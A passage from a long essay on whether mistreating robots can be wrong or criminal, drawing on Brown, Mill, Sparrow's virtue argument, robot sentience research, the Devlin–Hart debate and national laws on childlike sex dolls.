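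Lord Lowry's reasoning is closer to moralism. He described the men's desires as perverted and depraved, and said that homosexual sadomasochism could not be regarded as good for family life or the welfare of society. The latter could also be said of many lawful hobbies. His reasoning is also hard to reconcile with *R v Wilson* (1996), in which the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had branded his initials on his wife's buttocks with a hot knife at her request. The court compared the branding to a tattoo and said that what a married couple do by consent at home is not a proper matter for criminal investigation.

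The men in *Laskey* pointed to this difference as a sign of bias against homosexuals. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint because it found the *Wilson* case much less serious and because the trial judge had said he would treat heterosexuals the same way. The trial judge may have meant that, but Lowry's view of the men's sexuality probably had some influence on his conclusion, so people who want to extend *Brown* to robots would do better not to rely on him.

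Lowry did make one useful point about the burden of proof. The men's lawyers had argued as though the state were restricting a lawful activity. Lowry answered that injuring people was already a crime, so the men were asking for an exception and had to justify it. Whether or not this answers the men, the same reasoning helps the robot's owner. Damaging one's own belongings is not generally an offence, so anyone who wants to stop him is asking for a new prohibition and has to justify it.

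Mill might well have sided with the dissenters. In *On Liberty*, he allowed the law to disregard a competent adult's consent in one case, when a man tries to sell himself as a slave. A slave gives up all future use of his freedom, so respect for his freedom can't be a reason to hold him to the bargain. A man who can make the others stop by using a code word hasn't done that. If *Brown* is hard to reconcile with Mill even though men bled, it's a poor basis for making it a crime to mistreat machines, which don't bleed.

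Mustill also separated morality from law, a distinction that is useful in the dispute over robots. He expected most people to call the men's conduct "repulsively wrong", and he did not ask his colleagues to approve of it. He thought a person must settle such questions of private morality by his own conscience or under moral pressure from a religious or other community whose ideals he shares. In his view, the court had to decide only whether the acts fell under a law against violence.

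*Laskey* leaves room to argue for banning private acts on moral grounds. The European court ruled on grounds of health, and said that it did not need to decide whether protecting morals would also have justified the prosecution. It added that it was not questioning the state's power to deter such acts on moral grounds. The British government had argued that torture undermines the respect human beings owe each other. Judge Pettiti wanted to go further and let states punish demeaning sexual abuse even without physical harm.

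A ban on beating robots might therefore survive a challenge at the European Court of Human Rights. How much room the court gives governments depends partly on how important the activity is to the person, and beating a humanoid is probably less central to anyone's life than sex was to Dudgeon's. But the court can find that a government has stayed within its powers even when the law is a bad one, and it leaves many foolish laws in place.

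### Things that feel nothing

Some laws protect things that can't suffer. In England it is a crime to have sex with a corpse, even in private. The owner of a listed building, which the state protects for its historic interest, can face prosecution for removing an old staircase without permission, even if nobody outside the house can see it.

These are better examples for the critic than *Brown*, because neither involves injury to a living body. But a corpse was once a person who probably cared what would happen to their body, and the family usually still cares. Future generations lose something when an owner destroys the only staircase of its kind. A robot fresh off a production line was never a person and has no historic interest. A government might protect a unique robot that later generations would want to see, as it protects a painting, but it would have the same reason to prevent accidental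 damage as deliberate mistreatment.

A moralist can say, and many people would agree, that sex with a corpse would be vile even if the dead person had no family and had never minded the idea. Judgements like this condemn the act itself, and they are the most plausible examples for legal moralism. But they don't show that a machine that never lived has the same claim to respect as a dead person.

### If the robot might feel

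So far the man's robot has felt nothing. Suppose he buys a newer model, and neither he nor its maker can be sure whether it feels pain. The only difficulty is finding out, because if the robot does feel pain, the man is in the same position as Feinberg's John Doe, who tortured his own animals, and no new principle of liberty is needed.

People who base moral status on sentience disagree about what sentience requires. Some think feeling depends on being alive, with a body to maintain and a chemistry similar to ours. On that view, a humanoid made of motors and chips would feel nothing, however cleverly it behaved. Others think any system organised in the right way would feel, whatever it is made of.

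*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to assess whether an AI system is conscious. The method is to work out what features a conscious system should have according to each scientific theory of consciousness, then look for those features in the machine's internal workings. A 2023 report by many of the same researchers concluded that no AI system of the time seemed to be conscious, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one with the features on their list, and AI systems have changed a great deal since then.

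Their method assumes that the right kind of computation could be enough for consciousness, so it won't persuade someone who thines that feeling requires life. A machine could also be conscious without being sentient in the sense that matters here. It might dimly experience colours and shapes without anything feeling good or bad to it, in which case kicking it would not hurt it.

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), Danaher defends what he calls ethical behaviourism, the view that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that we agree has moral status, we should give the robot the same status. Nobody can look directly into another mind, so we rely largely on behaviour to judge that other people and animals have feelings. He thinks it would be arbitrary to ask for more evidence from a robot, though he doesn't claim that behaviour is all there is to a mind.

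This standard is more demanding than it may seem. A humanoid that flinches and says "please stop", but can't do much else, doesn't behave like a person or even a dog. A hurt dog also limps, guards its leg, and avoids the man for weeks. Danaher nevertheless thinks the standard may not be very high, and that robots may meet it soon if they don't already. In his view, if the robot were lifelike enough, the man's treatment of it would be something like animal abuse.

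Joanna Bryson opposes giving robots moral status. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that people design, make and own robots and set their goals. She wants robots to remain tools, with humans fully responsible for them. Since a robot's moral status would depend on how we choose to build it, she thinks we should not build any robots that we would have duties to.

Bryson's advice is good for manufacturers deciding what to build, but it doesn't help an owner if a company ignores it and builds a robot that feels. We can think a breeder should never have produced a dog with painful joints and still think its owner must not kick it.

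### When a designer wrote the cry

Injury makes a dog yelp by activating nerves much like ours, in a brain that shares a long evolutionary history with ours. A robot's designer chooses what makes it whimper, and could have made it whimper when its owner strokes it or sing when he breaks its arm. Critics of robot rights conclude that a robot's cries are no evidence of pain, and that people who feel sorry for it have been tricked.

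A sign is evidence of pain only if it is more likely to occur when there is pain than when there isn't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a robot can feel. If its maker programmed it to whimper at every hard knock, it will whimper whether or not it feels anything, so he should still think the chance is 1% no matter how many times he hears it.

Many newer robots use language models to talk, and these raise a subtler form of the difficulty. Nobody has to script their pleas, because the models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. That writing is full of people describing what hurts them, so the models can describe pain convincingly without feeling any. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, calls this the gaming problem in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). Behaviour that would be evidence of pain in an animal may appear in a robot only because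 its language model learned to imitate people.

Some researchers have looked for evidence of sentience other than what a machine says about itself. For *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues had language models play a simple game for points. In one version, they told the models that the highest-scoring choice would also bring pain, and varied how bad the pain would be. Several models gave up points once the stated pain passed a certain level. Similar trade-offs between food and electric shocks are part of the evidence that some animals are sentient. But the models were only given a description of pain, and their training text included many stories in which people avoid it, so the result doesn't show that they felt any.

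The objection from design is therefore a strong challenge to the evidence, and Danaher's view looks weakest here. He says that it doesn't matter how a robot came to behave as it does. Even if that history may not affect what the robot is, it matters a good deal to what we can infer from its behaviour.

A designed creature might still be able to feel. A baby's cry exists because it gets adults to help, and nobody thinks this makes it fake. An engineer might give a robot a damage signal that interrupts its other activity, makes it learn to avoid the cause, and gets worse the longer it lasts. If pain depends on how a system is organised, that robot would be a more serious candidate for pain than a doll with a perfect human scream, even if the robot never made a sound. People who judge by appearances could easily pity the doll instead.

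### What caution asks of an owner

Birch suggests that we take precautions for a being once there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient, and that the precautions be proportionate to the risk. A realistic possibility requires some evidence of sentience, not just the lack of proof that, say, a vacuum cleaner feels nothing. Otherwise we would owe something to every object in the house.

British law has already handled crabs and octopuses roughly in this way. After Birch and his team reviewed more than 300 studies, Parliament included these animals in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The Act set up a committee that examines whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare when making policy. It didn't make it a crime to boil a lobster at home. With robots, too, the first duties could fall on governments and manufacturers, who can learn much more than an owner can about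 how a machine works.

All robots of one model are also built alike, so either all of them can feel pain or none can. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a model feels pain is therefore a chance that every robot of that model can suffer, not a sign that one robot in a thousand does. One good investigation could settle the matter for every owner of that model, and it would be sensible to pay for it before passing a law about what people do to the robots at home.

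In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its chatbot models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation in extreme cases of persistent abuse. The company said it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status, and described the change as an easy precaution to reduce risks to their welfare, in case they had any. In tests before release, Opus 4 strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks and showed what looked like distress when users kept asking for harmful content. It also tended to end such conversations when it could.

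The models were to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user had failed, or if the user asked them to. They were not to do so when someone might be about to harm themselves or others. The user could immediately start a new conversation or edit earlier messages. Anthropic still called the moral status of its models deeply uncertain in a constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026.

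The apparent distress is subject to the gaming problem, since a model trained on human writing will naturally write like someone who is upset. A company also has an interest in making its product seem like more than a program. But the precaution inconveniences users so little that even weak evidence may justify it. Treating it as a precedent for criminal law would be a mistake, because a company that lets its chatbot leave a conversation is only deciding how its own service works. The robotic equivalent would be a humanoid that shuts itself down when its owner beats it.

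Too much caution can also do harm. If governments protected every robot that might conceivably feel, officials would have less time to protect children and dogs, whose pain is not in doubt. Manufacturers might claim that their robots have feelings to stop customers from opening and repairing them.

In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo (2025) propose that designers should make machines provoke feelings in people that fit the machines' real capacities and moral status. For a robot that feels nothing, this agrees with Flattery's advice to make it seem as little like a feeling creature as possible. Under the same policy, a robot that does feel should seem like it does, because people would readily kick it if it looked like an unfeeling object.

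An owner can apply the same idea at home. If his robot almost certainly feels nothing, he may turn off its whimpering. If there is a serious chance that it feels, turning off the whimpering and continuing to beat it would be a bit like cutting a dog's vocal cords. He should instead stop beating it, avoid leaving it in a state it tries hard to escape, and switch it off if he can't tell what is wrong with it.

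The owner can have a reason to stop hitting the robot without believing that it is sentient. Legislators should wait for evidence about how the machine works before they ban mistreating it, just as the Animal Welfare Act requires evidence before it is extended to invertebrates. The owner needn't wait for that evidence before he stops. If he only wants to hit something, he can buy a punchbag. If he wants something that begs, he would lose a pleasure by stopping, but that pleasure shouldn't count for much against a realistic chance that the begging is real.

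## Can mistreating a robot be wrong when nobody is harmed, and what may others do about it?

Suppose again that the robot certainly feels nothing, that beating it never leads the man to hurt anybody, and that nobody finds out. Sparrow thinks the man may still have done something wrong. His version of the character argument comes from virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that judges an act mainly by what sort of person would do it.

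### Why cruelty to a machine might be real cruelty

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's character consists partly of what he tends to feel, enjoy and imagine, as well as what he does.
2. Enjoying cruelty is a vice, even in somebody who never hurts anyone.
3. Only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot.
4. So anyone who takes pleasure in it shows a real vice, whatever happens afterwards.

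The first two steps are fairly easy to accept. If a man feels delight on hearing that a colleague's daughter is seriously ill, we think worse of him, even if he sends flowers and never tells anyone how he felt. His delight does the girl no harm. Anyone who insists that nothing can be bad unless it harms somebody would have to say there is nothing wrong with this man either.

Most of the dispute is about the third step, which Sparrow supports with cases. In one, a man beats his lifelike robot dog to "death". This example is slightly awkward because he seems furious rather than pleased. Fury at a cowering animal is also a fault, but it is a failure of self-control, and a man can have a terrible temper without enjoying anyone's pain.

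Another case involves a man with two robot butlers, one black and one white. He is polite and considerate to the white robot, but he orders the black one around, swears at it and sometimes beats it viciously. Sparrow suspects that many people will find this racist and wrong. *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (Sparrow, 2023) gives a similar example of someone who treats "male" robots well and "female" robots badly.

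The butlers are better evidence than the dog because the white robot serves as a control. If the man beat both robots, he might be testing them, or he might just hate robots. Neither explanation works if he beats only the black one. Unless it breaks down more often, the most likely explanation is his view of black people, which he presumably held before he bought the robots.

That raises a difficulty for Sparrow, who writes that cruelty to a robot may reveal something about a person's character, and that this gives us reason to criticise what the person does. A blood test can reveal an illness without causing it. Likewise, if the man was already a racist, perhaps the beating is only a symptom of what is wrong with him.

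A virtue ethicist can answer that people exercise a vice when they indulge it. Imagine two brothers who like the idea of making somebody beg for mercy. One is ashamed and tries to think about something else, while the other buys a humanoid robot so he can act it out every evening. Most of us would think better of the brother who resists, although neither hurts anybody. So there seems to be something wrong with indulging the wish, not only with having it.

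How often he indulges it also matters. Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, an earlier paper about sex robots, stresses that character shows over long periods rather than in isolated incidents. The man in the base case beats his robot on one evening, so we learn much less about him than we would from a habit.

### Why kindness to a robot earns no credit

Sparrow doesn't think kindness to a robot counts in a person's favour, even if cruelty to one counts against him. He imagines someone who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for "walks", gives it "treats" and speaks to it gently, and finds nothing admirable in this. He hasn't tested experimentally how many people agree, but his experience at conferences and seminars suggests that quite a few do.

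Part of his explanation is that we judge failed attempts at good and evil differently. We consider attempted murder nearly as bad as murder, even if the would-be murderer is hopelessly incompetent. Somebody who tries to help and fails gets less credit than somebody who succeeds, and if his attempt was hopeless, we start to doubt that he cared. Since nobody can hurt or help a robot, cruelty and kindness to it both fail, but the failure reduces the credit for kindness much more than the blame for cruelty.

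The rest of Sparrow's explanation relies on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, which is roughly an understanding of what makes a life go well and enough knowledge of the world to act on it. Aristotle held that every virtue requires practical wisdom, whereas a person can be vicious without it. A wise person knows that a machine doesn't benefit from a pat. Sparrow makes an exception for someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real dog. He also thinks that a person who winces when somebody kicks a robot dog may be showing real kindness, because the wince can come from concern for dogs.

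The comparison with attempted murder has a serious weakness. An incompetent poisoner believes that his poison will work, whereas the man in the base case knows that his robot feels nothing, so he isn't trying to cause pain. He is more like someone who stabs a photograph. If he wrongly believed that the robot could feel, the comparison would fit him very well. Since he doesn't, his fault can only lie in what he enjoys imagining.

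This makes the difference between cruelty and kindness look less secure, because people can imagine kind things too. Suppose a woman misses her dead dog, so she strokes a robot that looks like him, knowing it is a robot. Sparrow finds it difficult to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real dogs, but the woman seems to be doing that. Her affection is as real as the cruelty of a man who kicks the same robot because he would like to kick his neighbour's dog.

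We still might not call her kind, since she does nobody any good. Perhaps kindness requires an effort to do good, while cruelty requires only pleasure in the thought of harm. In that case Sparrow is right that the woman has done nothing virtuous, but we can still learn something about her from how she treats the robot, and he concedes that kindness to a robot is some evidence of a kind disposition. That is all he needs to conclude that cruelty to a robot can be a real vice, which is the conclusion that matters to the robot's owner.

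### Play, tests and bad days

People hit robots for many reasons. An engineer may be checking a robot's balance, an actor may be rehearsing, and plenty of people lose patience with machines. In January 2023, a young woman in Brisbane saw a dog-shaped robot trotting towards her and kicked it in the head. Sparrow called her impulse "quintessentially human". He suggested that hostility towards robots in shared spaces may be a sign of a healthy democracy, now that governments increasingly use them to spy on people and police them. So he doesn't think everyone who kicks a robot is cruel.

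What an act means to other people can differ from what it shows about the person who does it. In his paper on sex robots, Sparrow argues that an individual can't decide what his act represents, because meaning is social. Even if a man insists that he desires a woman-shaped robot only as a robot, other people will take the act to represent sex with a woman as long as men like him are a small minority.

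This is plausible as an account of what acts communicate. A man who gives a Nazi salute in the street can't expect people to accept that he was stretching. But if he had never heard of the Nazis, he wouldn't be a Nazi, however many people he offended. Viewers who saw Boston Dynamics employees kick Spot called it abuse, but that didn't make the employees cruel. To know whether the man in the base case is cruel, we have to know what he thinks he is doing.

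Danaher (2017), in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, also doubts that symbolism can settle the matter. He accepts that sex robots may represent people in objectionable ways, but argues that designers and societies can change what the robots represent, and that the consequences therefore matter most. This is a good reply to someone who objects only to what the beating represents, but it doesn't answer the character argument, which concerns what the man enjoys.

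Fiction is harder to deal with. Millions of people enjoy horror films, read about murderers and play villains in games, and they don't seem especially wicked. Some critics say these activities belong to a "magic circle" where ordinary moral judgement doesn't apply. Sparrow has some sympathy with them, because art and literature would be fraught if every thought they provoked committed us to something. But he points out that we do condemn racist representations, and he thinks someone who enjoys poring over accounts of rape and murder may well be vicious.

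Much depends on which part of the experience a person enjoys. Someone who reads a detective story usually wants to find out who committed the crime and hopes the police catch them. Someone who shoots soldiers in a video game mostly wants to win.

We can ask the same question about people who hit robots by imagining that the robot no longer pleads. The engineer's test would work just as well, and the young woman in Brisbane would probably have kicked the robot anyway. An actor might miss the pleading but could rehearse without it. But a man who bought the robot to hear it beg would lose interest. The character argument applies to him, even though the robot feels nothing, and it has little force against the others. An onlooker might have trouble telling them apart, because they may all hit the robot in the same way.

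### What people think when they watch

Sparrow's argument starts from intuitions, and Bartneck and Keijsers provide some evidence of how many people share them. They compared the abuse of a human with the same abuse of a computer-generated robot. Their participants watched the 14 clips of abuse and two clips in which the victim fights back, and rated all 16 on the seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required".

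On a scale where 1 means "forbidden", abuse of the human averaged 2.40 and abuse of the robot 2.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with only 127 participants, the true difference could be as large as about a third of a point. When Bartneck and Keijsers put back the 39 people they had excluded, abuse of the robot was rated slightly more acceptable, at 2.61 compared with 2.41, but the difference was still not significant by the usual standard.

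The difference was much clearer in the clips where the victim fights back. Participants gave the human an average of 3.74 and the robot 2.99, so they were less willing to accept violence from the robot, even though its movements were the same. They also saw the robot's violence as more abusive, which statistically accounted for the difference.

Bartneck and Keijsers consider Sparrow's idea that people condemn the abuse because of what it shows about the abuser. They think it more likely that participants saw the robot as humanlike, because the ratings differed between the robot and the man once the victim fought back. This difference isn't strong evidence for their view, since participants who simply thought of the robot as a human should have accepted its self-defence as readily as the man's. Sparrow's idea concerns the character of human abusers, so it doesn't clearly predict what people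 will think of a violent robot. The ratings look more like ordinary attitudes to dogs, as people object to beating a dog but also object if the dog bites back. Bartneck and Keijsers draw a similar comparison with animals.

The main limitation for the base case is that the researchers didn't tell participants whether the robot could feel. Some who condemned the kicks may have thought they hurt. The clips also showed several men ganging up on one victim, which people might dislike whoever the victim is. A closer test would tell half the participants that the robot feels nothing and that its owner is alone with it. If they judged the beating much less harshly than the others, their disapproval would have been mostly about pain.

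A survey could show whether Sparrow is explaining a common reaction or an unusual one, though even a perfect survey couldn't show that beating a robot is wrong. He says he is writing mainly for people who share his intuitions.

The ratings are even weaker evidence about what the law should be. Several of the things the bullies did to the human would obviously be crimes, yet the average rating for the human victim fell between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The participants were almost certainly not rating whether the acts should be illegal.

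### Does being wrong make it a matter for the law?

In *The Almost People*, a doctoral thesis in law, Ozturk (2022) argues that abusing robots is wrong and that the criminal law could forbid it. He accepts that not every wrong is a crime, and gives the example of adultery, which no European country punishes. To justify a ban, he assumes that abusing robots violates values that a society shares and may enforce. People have argued about that assumption since the 1950s.

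In 1957, a committee appointed by the British government recommended decriminalising private sex between consenting men. The judge Patrick Devlin objected to its reasoning. He held that "the invisible bonds of common thought" keep a society together, and that a society may therefore use the law to protect its shared morality, as it protects anything else it needs to survive. Wall (2023), in the introduction to *Enforcing Morality*, notes that Devlin himself favoured legalising gay sex but defended society's right to punish it if it judged this necessary.

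The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart became Devlin's main opponent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, Hart labelled Devlin a "legal moralist". He objected that Devlin had no evidence that societies fall apart when people depart from the accepted sexual morality in private. If Devlin meant instead that a society consists of its shared morality, every change in moral opinion would destroy one society and create another, and it would be strange to punish people for that.

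Wall adds an objection he calls devastating. If every society had an unqualified right to enforce its common morality, a society that believed in slavery would have a right to keep slaves. Devlin replied that lawmakers in a democracy should enforce the citizens' beliefs rather than their own. But a lawmaker also has a duty not to support unjust punishments, and Wall sees no reason why deference to the public should always override it.

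Devlin's argument gives little support to a law against beating robots. Few people have lived with lifelike robots, so there is hardly any settled morality about them for the law to protect. It is also hard to see how a society would drift apart because some of its members beat machines in private. A follower of Devlin might reply that the shared value is a hatred of cruelty in general, which we already enforce by protecting animals. But Hart thought those laws exist because animals suffer, not because tormenting them is immoral.

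In *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), Feinberg accepted that some things may be evil although they give nobody a grievance, but he doubted that this could justify punishment. Punishing someone whose wrongdoing harmed nobody makes him suffer although nobody had a complaint against him, whereas a court that imprisons a burglar can point to the people he robbed.

Feinberg distinguished bold liberals, who think that such evils are never a good reason for a criminal law, from cautious ones, who think that they are a reason but hardly ever a strong enough one. Neither would make the man's treatment of his robot a crime. A cautious liberal could agree with everything Sparrow says about the man and still think that his cruelty doesn't justify a conviction.

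*Devlin Was Right*, an article that sides with Devlin, lists ideals of virtue and character among the things that liberals think the law may not enforce. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to turn the character argument into a law, because the argument is entirely about virtue and vice. A supporter of such a law has to explain why character is the state's business, and two present-day legal moralists offer explanations.

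Antony Duff thinks we have good reason to make something a crime if, and only if, it is a public wrong, meaning a wrong that properly concerns people as fellow citizens. A public wrong can happen in private, as when a man beats his wife in their bedroom. Some wrongs, such as forgetting her birthday, aren't public wrongs. Duff accepts that other considerations can outweigh the reason to criminalize. Danaher has used the idea of public wrongs in his cautious case for banning some uses of sex robots.

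The owner of the two butlers in Sparrow's example comes closest to committing a public wrong, because citizens owe each other respect as equals and he evidently doesn't respect some of them. But he could express the same contempt in a private diary, and few people would want to prosecute him for that. His racism becomes the community's business when he turns down a black applicant for a job or threatens a neighbour. The man in the base case hasn't expressed contempt for any group of citizens, so the state has even less reason to concern itself with him under Duff's test.

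Wall would let the law go further. In *Enforcing Morality* (2013), an article that preceded the book, he defends a presumption that the criminal law may properly enforce morality even where nobody harms or disrespects anyone else. He means sound moral standards, not whatever a society believes, so his own objection about slavery doesn't apply to his view.

*Enforcing Morality through Criminal Law (Part Three)* (2014), a post on Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, summarises Wall's argument that if the law may protect people's well-being, it may also help them to live well. On Wall's view, living well requires deserved self-respect, and to deserve it a person must pursue a sound idea of what is good and care about his own character. A man who regularly makes a robot beg for mercy presumably does not meet these requirements, so Wall's argument gives the state some reason to discourage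 him, even if he never hurts anyone.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that people can't respect themselves unless they shape their own characters, and that they aren't doing so when the government makes them accept its values in place of their own. Wall replies that nobody escapes the influence of others, and that governments also influence people by doing nothing. A government that can foresee that a bad practice will spread and chooses not to discourage it bears some responsibility for the moral surroundings in which people grow up.

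This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a government can avoid influencing people, but it doesn't show that a ban would improve the man's character. If he stops beating his robot only because he fears a fine, he still wants to beat it. A ban might change what people want in the long run, as drink-driving laws may have done, but supporters of a ban would need evidence for that.

In *Enforcing Morality*, a review of Wall's book, Arneson (2025) doubts that an act can be wrong if it doesn't affect anybody's welfare. Wall thinks that two gladiators who freely agree to fight to the death may wrong themselves, because they fail to respect themselves as rational beings. The robot isn't a rational being, so this reasoning could apply to its owner only if he degrades himself by beating it.

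Arneson's doubt is about what we owe to one another, so it is consistent with the view that some faults wrong nobody. The man who is glad that his colleague's daughter is ill has such a fault, and so does the man who enjoys hearing his robot beg. We can think badly of both men without thinking that they owe anyone an explanation or should be fined.

### What it would take to enforce a ban at home

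Wall himself warns that the criminal law is expensive, prone to mistakes and open to abuse. These problems would be especially serious for a law against beating robots in private. A neighbour who hears pleading through the wall can't easily tell whether it comes from a robot, a television or a person, and should call the police in case it is a person.

The most obvious source of evidence is the robot itself, which may well have cameras and microphones. But a law requiring robots to record and report their owners would put surveillance in every home that has one, including the homes of people who never mistreat their robots.

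Even a complete recording might not show what the man enjoys, which is what Sparrow's argument condemns him for. If the law ignored his motives, it would also apply to the engineer and the actor. If prosecutors had to prove that he enjoyed the begging, the law would intrude very far into his private life for the sake of a machine that feels nothing. They would want to search his messages, his browsing history and perhaps his diary for signs of what he likes to imagine.

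### What can others do without punishing him?

For Wall, enforcement includes much more than punishment. A government can also enforce a standard by refusing to subsidise something or by officially expressing disapproval. It could, for example, help disabled people buy household robots but not pay extra for models that scream. That would cost a cruel owner a little money and wouldn't require anybody to watch him.

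His friends can also talk to him about it. Even Mill would allow this, provided they are trying to persuade him and not to punish him. The character argument gives them a better objection than that his hobby upsets them. They can ask him what he gets out of the begging and whether he likes being someone who enjoys it. They should listen to his answer, because he may have a harmless reason, such as rehearsing for a play.

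Companies can set conditions on the robots they sell. Boston Dynamics, for instance, forbids customers to use Spot to harm or intimidate people. A company could also make customers promise not to abuse the robot itself. Someone who dislikes this condition can buy from another company, so it restricts him less than a law would. He would have less choice if every manufacturer imposed it. If a company enforced the condition by watching people through their robots' cameras, the condition would be worse than the abuse.

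It would be simpler not to build robots that reward cruelty. Sparrow argues that designing a robot for users who want to act out a rape expresses contempt for women more strongly than using one does, because it takes a team of engineers, a budget and a great deal of thought. He also holds engineers responsible for misuse they could easily have predicted. By the same reasoning, a company that programs a humanoid to plead more desperately the harder its owner hits it would be responsible if some customers abused it.

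Whitby wanted professional codes to deal with such matters. In 2010, he, Bryson and other British researchers drew up principles for people who build robots. One principle is that designers should not use a deceptive appearance to exploit vulnerable users, and should make clear that a robot is a machine. The principles aren't binding, but a professional body or an employer could adopt a rule like this one and enforce it without entering a private home.

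Some researchers have tried to make robots that discourage abuse. According to Bartneck and Keijsers, people's aggression towards robots is remarkably persistent, and researchers have struggled to find responses that deter it. The team that watched children obstruct Robovie 2 in Osaka had some success with avoidance. They built a statistical model of when children were likely to abuse the robot, so that it could move away beforehand, towards taller people who were probably adults. This reduced the abuse when they tried it in a real shopping mall.

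That wouldn't work in the base case, because there is nobody else for the robot to move towards, and a cruel owner might enjoy chasing it. A robot could instead withdraw, like Shelly, the robotic tortoise that retreats into its shell when a child hits it.

Having the robot protest seems less promising. A robot that says it is frightened may make a decent owner stop, but a decent owner is unlikely to beat it in the first place. Many of the children who abused a robot in a shopping mall did so because they enjoyed it or wanted to see how it would react, and a robot that begs gives such people more to enjoy. Even if pleading saved some robots, it would mislead their owners. Sparrow has long objected to robots that encourage users to believe in thoughts and emotions the robots don't have, and an unfeeling robot designed to say it is frightened does this.

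Designing a robot not to protest can create a different problem. Sparrow points out that a sex robot that can refuse allows its user to act out a rape, while one that always consents represents a woman who never says no. A humanoid that cheerfully accepts every blow might likewise represent a person whom others may treat however they like. Sparrow suggests making sex robots look so much like machines that they don't represent people at all, which is close to Flattery's advice to designers and would work just as well for household robots.

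A household robot could also switch itself off for an hour after a hard blow, without a cry or a reproach. Many factory robots that work next to people already stop when they bump into something. As long as the manufacturer explains this feature to customers before they buy, it deceives nobody. The owner could still smash the robot, but hitting a silent machine is a poor substitute for hitting one that begs.

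## May the law forbid the private use of a childlike sex doll or robot?

Australia and Germany can send people to prison for keeping a childlike sex doll at home, even if nobody else ever sees it. The doll is the person's own property and feels nothing. Unlike *Brown*, these laws therefore seem to give critics of the liberty argument an example of a liberal state punishing private conduct with an object that can't be a victim.

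Most of the laws were written with dolls in mind, but much the same arguments apply to robots. Danaher (2019), in *Regulating Child Sex Robots*, puts dolls and robots on a single scale. A doll looks human but doesn't move or respond, and adding a recorded voice would make it slightly robotic.

### What the laws cover

British prosecutors first used customs law. In 2017 they applied an 1876 act, which bans the import of indecent or obscene articles, to several people who had ordered dolls from abroad. One of them, a former school governor named David Turner, got 16 months in prison. According to LBC's *Child-like sexual abuse dolls could be banned under new draft law*, officers found two more dolls in his home, and his computers and drives contained more than 34,000 indecent images of children.

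The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Sex Dolls*, gives seven years as the maximum sentence for the customs offence and treats selling a childlike doll as an offence under the Obscene Publications Act 1959. The law firm Kingsley Napley also lists sending one by post as an offence. None of these offences covers simply having a doll at home, and some people order parts and assemble them to avoid prosecution.

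Munira Wilson, a Liberal Democrat MP, has introduced a bill to close this gap in England and Wales. LBC's *Ban on child-like sex dolls a step closer after first vote* reports that it passed its second reading without debate in September 2026. The maximum sentence would be five years, according to the UK government's *New law to ban depraved child-like sexual abuse dolls*. The bill reached committee in October, and UK Parliament's *Child-like Sexual Abuse Dolls (Offences) Bill* (2026) shows that it had not become an Act by early November.

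In 2019, Australia made it a crime to possess a childlike sex doll. The government's explanatory memorandum listed this as one of the bill's purposes. The offence covers a doll or other object that resembles someone under 18 and that a reasonable person would think is probably meant for simulated sex. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

Germany added section 184l to its criminal code in 2021. Buying or possessing a childlike sex doll is punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine, and making or selling one by up to five years in prison. The German government feared that using a doll could awaken or strengthen a wish to do the same to a real child.

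The United States has no federal offence specific to these dolls. In June 2018 the House of Representatives passed the CREEPER Act, which would have banned importing, distributing and selling them, but the Senate never passed it. A second version, introduced in 2020 and again in 2021, failed too. Some states have made possession a crime, including Florida in 2019 and Kentucky in 2024.

| Place | Is possession at home a crime? | Maximum sentence for possession | Main reason given |
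|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, existing law | No, though importing and selling are | None | Obscenity, and a suspected link with other offences |
| England and Wales, 2026 bill | Yes, if it passes | 5 years | To protect children and help police track suspects |
| Australia | Yes | 15 years | Dolls may normalise abuse and lead to offending |
| Germany | Yes | 3 years | Dolls may encourage abuse of real children |
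| United States, 2018 federal bill | No, and it failed | None | Dolls may normalise abuse and lead to rape |
| Florida, Kentucky and some other states | Yes | Varies | Similar fears about abuse |

Politicians often condemn the dolls as vile, but the reasons they give for the laws are mostly about real children. Some claim that using a doll makes a person more likely to abuse a child. Wilson adds that owning one is a warning sign. She says police can keep track of someone found with indecent images, because he goes on the sex offenders register, but not someone found with only a doll.

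Her argument would work even if dolls had no effect on anyone's behaviour, because people who are already dangerous might be more likely to buy them. But then the law would punish a man because owning a doll suggests that he is dangerous. English courts can impose a sexual harm prevention order on a convicted offender, which forbids him to do particular things, much as Mill would have forbidden a man with a record of drunken violence to get drunk again. Such an order is narrower than a possession offence, which also covers people with no criminal record.

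### What American courts say about private possession

American judges have been ruling on what a person may keep at home for more than fifty years. Their cases are about films and pictures, not dolls, but they distinguish material that involves a real child from material that doesn't.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police found three reels of obscene film in a man's home, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. Obscene material is, roughly, sexual material that most people in a community would find patently offensive and that has no serious value. The First Amendment's protection of free speech doesn't cover selling it. Georgia claimed a right to protect the man's mind from its effects, but the Supreme Court held that the state couldn't punish him for merely possessing it at home.

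The court treated images of children differently in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), which concerned a man who had sold two films of boys to an undercover officer. It allowed states to ban such films even if they weren't legally obscene, because making them involved abusing children, the films were a permanent record of the abuse, and the money from sales gave people a reason to make more.

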